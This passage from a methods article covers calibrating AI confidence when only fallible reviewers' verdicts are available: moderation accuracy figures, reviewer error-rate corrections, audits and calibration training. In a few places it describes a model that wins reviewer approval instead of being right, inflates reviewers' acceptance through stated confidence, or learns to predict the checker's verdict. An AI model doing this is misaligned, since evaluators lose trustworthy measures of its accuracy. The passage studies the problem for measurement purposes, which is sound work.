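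The choice of training text can also make a model's confidence too high for a group, even if every label is right. In early tests, Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy. A second audit found that most training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to associate the identity terms themselves with toxicity. For African-American English, Hartmann and colleagues say that nobody outside Jigsaw can tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of text caused the problem, because Jigsaw didn't document them.

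Checking calibration separately for each group of raters can miss large disagreements between the groups. Bisharat and colleagues used a dataset in which men and women judged whether short texts were ironic. Men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%, but the two groups' majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. A model that gave every text a 31% chance of being ironic would look almost perfectly calibrated to both groups without predicting any of those disagreements.

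In the same experiment, a model trained on majority labels matched men's votes better than women's. Recalibrating it improved the match for both groups, and training on the full votes improved it again, but the gap between men and women hardly changed, at 0.037 and then 0.038 on the Brier score. A single probability per item can't match both groups when they disagree. Sparser votes from women could explain some of the gap. Irony is also a much lower-stakes question than abuse, so the size of the gap may be different in moderation.

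In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for differences of this kind in hate-speech detection, using two datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. For each annotator, they compared how well a model's probabilities fitted that person's labels with how well they fitted the majority's. They then measured how far each group's pattern diverged from the pattern for all annotators. The divergence was usually smallest for men's labels and largest for non-white annotators'. They also found no correlation between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy.

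These results suggest that a model can predict two groups' labels equally well while its confidence fits one of them worse. But the evidence is weak. The divergences were tiny, about 0.01 at most, and in one dataset they were smallest for non-white men, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of bias by ethnicity. With only 11 models, the researchers could easily have missed a correlation with accuracy. The measure also doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low for any group, so a developer can't use it to decide how to correct the model's confidence.

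### What platforms count as an error

Platforms publish accuracy figures for far more decisions than any of these studies cover. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The reporting template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has separate sections for complaints and out-of-court disputes and for automated moderation and "indicators of accuracy", so an error rate is not simply the share of appeals that succeed.

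For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy. Its next report covered about 112 million removals, partly because it included comments for the first time. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions "were later confirmed as accurate". Taken literally, that would mean roughly 2.5 million wrong automated removals in six months. The 99.2% figure describes TikTok's moderation systems as a whole and the 97.6% figure only automated decisions, so the two don't show that TikTok became less accurate.

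"Confirmed" suggests that somebody checked the decisions again, but the percentage alone doesn't show who checked them or against what standard. If moderators re-examined a random sample, the figure measures how often they agreed with the system. The figure could be much too high if every removal counted as accurate unless an appeal reversed it.

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 automated removals and 50,000 are wrong. Users appeal one in ten of the wrong removals and one in a hundred of the correct ones. The platform's reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong removals that are appealed and 5% of the correct ones.

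| Removals | Number | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Right | 950,000 | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,500 | 4,475 |

True accuracy is 95%. If the platform counts only reversals as errors, it can report 99.6%, because it treats the 45,000 unappealed mistakes as correct decisions. Yet 31% of appeals succeed. The platform could advertise the 99.6% while its critics quote the 31%, and readers couldn't tell from either figure that 5% of removals were wrong.

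The platform has treated a removal that nobody appeals as one that reviewers agree with. Only 8% of wrong removals are both appealed and reversed, so in the agreement formula f is 92%, while t is almost 100%. A model calibrated to these records would be 92% confident in a removal that was certain to be wrong. Reported accuracy also barely changes when the quality of decisions does. If the number of wrong removals doubled, it would fall only from 99.6% to 99.2%. If the platform made appealing harder and half as many people did it, reported accuracy would rise to 99.8%, even though the decisions were no better.

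Real appeals succeed about as often as in this example. Since the Act came into force, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Independent bodies that hear disputes outside the platforms overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of resolved cases, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Neither figure is an error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to contest a decision when they think they have a good case.

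Even a reversal doesn't always prove that the platform made a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of the decisions covered by its first report. But in some of these cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

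Harmful posts that a system leaves up don't affect the accuracy of its removals, so a platform could report near-perfect accuracy by automatically removing only the most blatant violations, however many others it missed. Users can challenge some of the posts left up, since Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes over potentially violating content that platforms didn't remove, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

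## Estimating true calibration from imperfect reviewers

A developer who has only reviewers' verdicts can try to work backwards from them to the truth. If the developer knows how often reviewers accept right and wrong answers, the agreement formula can be solved for true accuracy:

m = (q − f)/(t − f).

The lenient reviewer from earlier accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so an agreement rate of 78.5% implies an accuracy of (0.785 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 70%. Repeating this calculation for each level of stated confidence converts a plot of agreement into an estimate of true calibration.

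The estimate is accurate only if t and f are. If f is actually 50%, the same agreement rate implies an accuracy of 63%. Dividing by t − f also magnifies any sampling error in q, by a factor of 1.8 for this reviewer and by much more for a worse one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured t − f for language models that judged other models' answers to MMLU-Pro. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers to biology questions, t − f was only 0.09, so a one-point error in the agreement rate would shift the estimated accuracy by almost 11 points. For the same judge and subject, t − f was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers.

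Rates measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, but B's mistakes are more convincing, so the reviewer accepts 55% of them and agrees with 81% of B's answers overall. A developer who uses the rates measured on A will estimate B's accuracy at about 75% and conclude that B is better. Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology data, where the correction made the more accurate model look clearly worse.

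Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of right answers changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. They treat human verdicts as the truth, so their method can recover what people would have said from a language model's verdicts, but it does not correct the people's own mistakes.

### Finding the error rates without outcomes

Under strong assumptions, we can estimate t and f without learning which answers were right. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this for two medical tests given to two populations. The same method works for two reviewers and two groups of questions. Here are some invented results.

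| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 agreed | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Reviewer 2 agreed | 83% | 55% |
| Both agreed | 77.75% | 46.75% |
| Both would agree if their verdicts were unrelated | 74.285% | 37.125% |

1. Each reviewer's agreement rate is f + (t − f)m, and only m differs between the groups. Reviewer 1's rate is 0.22 higher on easy questions, which must equal that reviewer's t − f times the difference in accuracy, D. Reviewer 2's rate is 0.28 higher. Multiplying the two gives 0.0616, which is the product of both reviewers' t − f, times D².
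2. The reviewers agree with the same answers more often than unrelated verdicts would, because a right answer tends to win over both of them. This excess equals the same product times m(1 − m). It is 0.03465 for easy questions and 0.09625 for hard ones.
3. Dividing each excess by 0.0616 cancels everything about the reviewers. It leaves m(1 − m)/D², which is 0.5625 for easy questions and 1.5625 for hard ones. Accuracies of 90% and 50% satisfy both equations.
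4. D is therefore 0.4, and reviewer 1's t − f is 0.22/0.4 = 0.55. Since that reviewer agrees with 67.5% of hard answers, f is 0.675 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.40, and t is 0.95. The same steps give 0.90 and 0.20 for reviewer 2.

The equations have a second solution in which "right" and "wrong" are swapped. To rule it out, the developer has to assume that reviewers accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

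*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which used the method, lists three other assumptions. The condition must be more common in one population than the other, the tests must work equally well in both, and their errors must be independent given an animal's true status. For reviewers, independence means that if we already know an answer is wrong, learning that one reviewer accepted it doesn't change the chance that another did. Equal performance is also a demanding assumption, since reviewers may well miss more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones.

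*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives a counting rule by which one group is enough if there are three reviewers. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the accuracy and each reviewer's t and f. With a fourth reviewer, there are more numbers than unknowns, so the developer can begin to check whether the model fits.

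Dawid and Skene published the standard method for three or more reviewers in 1979. It starts with a guess at each reviewer's error rates and uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is right. It then re-estimates the error rates, treating those probabilities as partial labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A reviewer who keeps accepting answers that the others reject gets a high f and has little influence. The method can converge on a poor solution, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

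### Correcting the calibration error

Hanada and Futami use these estimates to correct the ECE. Their models give the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and annotators label the same questions. Here t is the chance that an annotator says yes when the true answer is yes, and f is the chance when it is no. They replace each label A, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with

(A − f)/(t − f).

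If t is 0.95 and f is 0.40, a yes counts as 1.09 and a no as −0.73. Neither is a sensible label for a single question, but their average over many questions equals the true share of yeses. If 78.5% of the labels in a bin are yes, the corrected average is 70%. In each bin, the corrected ECE compares that average with the model's average probability. With several annotators, the method gives more weight to those whose corrected labels are less noisy.

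Hanada and Futami prove that the error in the corrected ECE comes from the choice of bins, the limited number of questions, and errors in the estimated rates t and f. More questions reduce the sampling error and, if the assumptions hold, improve the estimated rates. In a simulation with 8,000 questions and a perfectly calibrated model, the corrected ECE was still off by 1.3 points on average, so a model with a small corrected ECE can have no miscalibration.

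They then tested recalibration on four datasets about income, credit, mortgages and medical spending. They trained six kinds of model on each and simulated two to four annotators who mislabelled between 2% and 30% of the cases in each class. Histogram recalibration sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the share of yes labels in its bin. The table gives the ECE against the original labels.

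| Dataset | Before recalibration | Fitted to annotators' average label | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Recalibrating to the annotators' labels made calibration worse on three datasets and barely changed it on the fourth, while the correction removed most of the error on all four. The correction doesn't help every recalibration method, though. Temperature scaling on corrected labels left the error on MEPS slightly higher than before, at 12.09, because a single temperature can't fix every kind of miscalibration.

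These simulated annotators made independent mistakes at fixed rates, as the method assumes. The results show that the algebra works with realistic amounts of data, but not that real annotators behave this way. To test that, Hanada and Futami used CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs, each labeled by three people. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and used the photographs' original labels as the truth.

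| Histogram recalibration | ECE against people's average label | ECE against original labels | Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Fitted to people's average label | 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Fitted to corrected labels | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who could see only the people's labels would have chosen the middle row, which has twice the true error of the model they started with. The corrected ECE ranked the three versions correctly without using the original labels. This is encouraging, since nobody had arranged for these people's errors to be independent. But few people really mistake a frog for a lorry, so most of the errors were probably slips or carelessness, which are about as close to independent as human errors get. Radiologists looking for a faint nodule are a much harder case, because their errors are less likely to be independent.

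Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, applies the same inversion to temperature scaling on medical images, but starts from different information. The method estimates the rate of wrong labels while training the classifier, then corrects the accuracy in each bin. Penso points out that this is easier than cleaning the data, because calibration needs only the average accuracy in a bin, so nobody has to identify the wrong labels. Penso also found that ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels could leave a model worse calibrated than no scaling at all.

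*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses no error rates and instead gives less weight to any label that contradicts a confident prediction by the model. On nine small datasets with artificially corrupted labels, this cut the average ECE of random-forest models from 0.158 to 0.053 when 10% of labels were wrong, and from 0.212 to 0.127 when 30% were wrong. When 40% were wrong, it raised the average ECE from 0.185 to 0.198.

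Even when label noise is low, the method is poor at finding a model's confident mistakes. If a model is 95% sure of a wrong answer and a reviewer correctly objects, that objection is treated as one of the least reliable labels. The method can still help when the model is mostly right and the labels contain random errors.

### Votes are not ready-made probabilities

If a developer combines the reviewers' votes into a probability and uses that as the target, the target may itself be miscalibrated. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested the calibration of such probabilities on 39 datasets labelled by people. Majority voting, with the vote share as its confidence, was underconfident. Dawid–Skene and two other methods that model each annotator's reliability were overconfident.

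| Method | Average ECE | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| GLAD | 13.7% | 6.1% |
| CrowdFM | 12.5% | 4.3% |

As with the 101 judges earlier, a modest majority can be almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the crowd grows, a vote share can become calibrated only if the annotators' average accuracy approaches 100%.

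They also prove that the ideal aggregator, which knows every reviewer's error rates, is perfectly calibrated if errors are independent. Dawid–Skene is probably overconfident in practice partly because reviewers' errors are not independent. Suppose three lenient reviewers all accept an answer that had a 70% chance of being right. The chance rises to 97% if their errors are independent, but only to 85% if they always make the same mistakes, because the second and third verdicts then add no information.

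Temperature scaling cut Dawid–Skene's calibration error by roughly half or more, but Singer and colleagues fitted the temperature to true labels. Averaging several aggregators before scaling lowered majority voting's ECE further, to 8.5%, and this too requires true labels. A developer who has such labels can also use them to check the model directly.

### When reviewers share mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and these methods can fail completely when it does, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. All its right answers look right, but so do 40% of its wrong ones. Each reviewer accepts 95% of answers that look right and 5% of those that don't, and the reviewers' verdicts are independent once we know whether an answer looks right.

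Altogether, 82% of the answers look right. Dawid–Skene will divide the answers into those that reviewers accept 95% of the time and those that they accept 5% of the time, and will estimate the model's accuracy at 82%. The model's actual accuracy is 70%, and each reviewer accepts 41% of wrong answers. The raw agreement rate of about 79% was closer to the truth than the corrected figure.

The two-type model fits the verdicts perfectly, so no statistical test on them can reveal the mistake. Hiring a hundred more reviewers would make the 82% estimate more precise without correcting it. Hui and Walter's method fails in the same way. The corrected ECE would be zero for an AI model that always gave 82% confidence.

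Researchers who evaluate medical tests know this problem well. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that independence often fails because two tests measure the same biomarker, or because every test is worse at detecting mild disease. Ignoring the dependence biases the estimated error rates. When reviewers with the same training look at the same ambiguous scan, their errors are dependent in much the same way.

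Some newer methods try to model the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators in which assuming independence almost certainly produces the wrong label, even with the correct error rates for each annotator. Its method instead estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. *JABER* (2026) tracks both the possibility that the current label is correct and the possibility that the reviewers share a bias, and updates both as new judgments come in. Such methods should be less overconfident about unanimous verdicts. But to tell whether reviewers agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias, the methods need some outside information or assumption, which the verdicts in the example above don't provide. Kohli found that established aggregation methods could not recover the accuracy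 that nine language-model judges lost through shared errors.

Hanada and Futami's correction assumes that reviewers' error rates are the same at every level of the model's confidence, which can also fail when reviewers see the model's answer and confidence. In the earlier example of a self-confirming model, reviewers accepted more wrong answers as the model's stated confidence rose, with f increasing from 40% at a confidence of 50% to 55% at 75%. A developer who measured f on the 50% answers and used it on the 75% answers would estimate that 64% of the latter were right, when only 50% were. Reviewers also share mistakes, because they all see the same persuasive answer.

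### Auditing a random sample

The dependable remedy is for the developer to draw a random sample of the answers, find out the truth for each one, and calculate how often the model was right. As the FDA's warning about discrepant resolution implies, the sample has to include answers on which the reviewer and the model agreed. With the lenient reviewer and a model that is 70% accurate, 15% of those answers are wrong.

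A random audit needs no assumptions about reviewers, but it is imprecise. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error with 200 verified cases is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. Halving that interval takes 800 cases. Measuring calibration takes even more, because it requires an accuracy estimate for each level of confidence. Splitting 200 cases evenly into ten confidence bins leaves 20 in each, so each bin's accuracy is uncertain by about 20 points either way. An audit of 200 cases can be enough to show that a model is overconfident on average and to fit a one-parameter correction such as temperature scaling, but not to estimate a reliable calibration curve.

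Prediction-powered inference makes the sample go further by combining it with the cheap verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation for right-or-wrong answers:

estimated accuracy = agreement rate on all answers − (agreement rate in the audit − accuracy in the audit).

Suppose reviewers agreed with 78.5% of 10,000 answers. In a random audit of 200 of those answers, reviewers agreed with 81%, but only 72.5% were right. Agreement overstated accuracy by 8.5 points in the audit, so the estimated accuracy for all 10,000 is 78.5 − 8.5 = 70%. The audit alone would have given a higher estimate, 72.5%, because by chance it contained slightly too many answers that reviewers agreed with.

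If the audit is random and its outcomes are correct, this estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the reviewers make, even if they all make the same ones or are swayed by the model. Bad reviewers only make it less precise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment from the reviewers' verdicts by a number λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the verdicts and gives the accuracy measured in the audit alone, while setting it to 1 gives the formula above.

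The following figures assume the lenient reviewer, 200 verified cases, unlimited verdicts and a model that is right 70% of the time. They come from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference* and in Lee and colleagues' paper.

| Method | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|
| Inversion, with t and f estimated from the audit | 8.2 |
| Audit alone | 6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.3 |
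| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.0 |

Inversion does worse than ignoring the verdicts, because it uses the audit only to estimate t and f and then divides by their difference. It makes more sense when t and f come from a large earlier audit and the developer has good reason to think they still apply. PPI++ gives this developer about as much precision as 320 verified cases would. For agree-or-disagree verdicts, PPI++ is nearly the same as measuring accuracy separately among accepted and rejected answers, then weighting the two by their known shares.

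The gain can easily be smaller. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language models' ratings of work-related responses with workers' own ratings. It found that adding the models' predictions to the workers' ratings did not consistently reduce the error, and that it widened the confidence intervals at every sample size tested.

Plain prediction-powered inference can also give very inaccurate estimates when the scores it combines with human labels are on an unsuitable scale. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used it with 100 human labels to estimate how often people preferred a model's responses. The typical error was about 70 percentage points, compared with under 4 for the human labels alone. Rescaling the scores first removed the extra error, but the estimate was barely better than with the labels alone. Agree-or-disagree verdicts don't have this scale problem, but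 a developer should still compare the combined interval with the one from the audit alone to check whether the verdicts helped.

### Training on questions with known answers

An audit corrects a model's confidence after the fact. A developer can instead train the model to state calibrated confidence on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and hope that the calibration carries over to other questions.

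Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't do this. A wrong guess costs no more than an admission of doubt, so the model has no reason to signal uncertainty, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in an answer using a reward based on the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a proper scoring rule with the reward for being right, a method known as RLCR. With the Brier score, the model's reward is

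correctness − (p − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and p is the stated confidence. The first term is necessary. Without it, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. If the answer has probability m of being right, honest reporting earns m − m(1 − m), which is m² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true probability.

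*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from a practical starting point. It considers users with different risk tolerances, each of whom wants the model to abstain if its confidence is below some threshold, and averages the reward over them.

The argument requires a reliable checker. If answers are scored by a reviewer's approval instead of by correctness, honest reporting scores q² instead of m², so the model gains by choosing answers that reviewers are likely to accept.

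Evidence on how well the training carries over to new questions is mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Its method, in which the model states its confidence both before and after reasoning, had a lower ECE than the best method in which the model states it only once, on both tests and for both sizes of model. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR were overconfident by 23 points on a hard mathematics test, 29 on a reasoning test and 52 on open factual questions. An extra stage of training beforehand cut the ECE on the factual questions from 52% to 31%, which is still too high to be useful. On easier mathematics, the same kind of model was underconfident.

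Separate tools that estimate a model's confidence have a similar problem. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) tested probes, which read a model's internal activity, and assessor models, which judge its answers. Both could improve calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to programming and factual questions.

All of these tests use questions with known answers, since nobody could score them otherwise. They measure transfer from one checkable subject to another, and even that transfer is uneven. We don't know whether the training carries over to questions that nobody can check. As with the AI guarding the diamond, the developer can't tell from good training scores whether a model has learned to report its own chance of being right or to predict the checker's verdict. The closest feasible test would use questions that can't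 be checked during training but can be checked later, such as a prognosis that follow-up will settle. The developer could then compare the model's confidence with both the doctors' opinion at the time and the eventual outcome.

### Collecting and reporting the verdicts

Blind review makes every correction in this section more believable, because it removes the model's influence as a source of shared mistakes. Reviewers can still share a misconception, so blind review doesn't replace an audit. When reviewers have to see the answer, as with a long report, the developer can at least hide the model's confidence and the other reviewers' verdicts.

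Researchers also need to decide which event the scores should predict before fitting a correction. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, recalibrating the models' scores to workers' average ratings almost eliminated the error in the average. But estimates of the share of responses workers would accept, based on the same scores, were typically off by 10.7 points. Fitting directly to acceptance reduced that error to 0.1 points or less.

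Agreement and accuracy belong in separate columns, each with its own sample size. For answers given with 80% confidence, a developer could report that blind reviewers agreed with 78.5% of 10,000 answers, and that 70% of a random sample of 200 were right, with a 95% interval from 64% to 76%. If nobody has checked any outcomes, the accuracy column should stay empty. An estimate obtained by inversion or from a panel's votes can go beside that column, along with the values of t and f it relies on and the reasons for thinking that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.
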